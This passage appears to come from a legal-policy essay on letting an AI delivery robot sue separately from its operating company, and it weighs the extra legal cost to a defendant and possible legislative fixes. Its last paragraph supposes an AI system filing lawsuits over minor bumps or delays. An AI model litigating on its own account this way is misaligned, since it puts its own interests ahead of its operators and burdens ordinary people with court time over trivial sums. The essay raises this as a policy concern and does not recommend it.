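Even if the man owes no more in total, he now has two opponents, and settling with the company doesn't end the robot's claim. If defending that claim separately costs him $2,000 in legal fees, he spends more than three times what the claim is worth. Even if he wins, he may be unable to recover his costs, because the robot has no money.

A legislature could reduce this burden by requiring the company and the robot to sue together and making the company pay if the robot loses. It could also let the company bring the whole claim and pass on the robot's share, so that the man would face one opponent, as he does now.

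The number of lawsuits might still grow. Operators seldom sue over a damaged delivery robot because a lawyer can cost more than the robot. An AI system that could write its own complaint might sue every time someone knocked it over or blocked its way for 15 minutes. These suits would deter some vandals, but they would also make people miss a day of work to appear in court over a few dollars.
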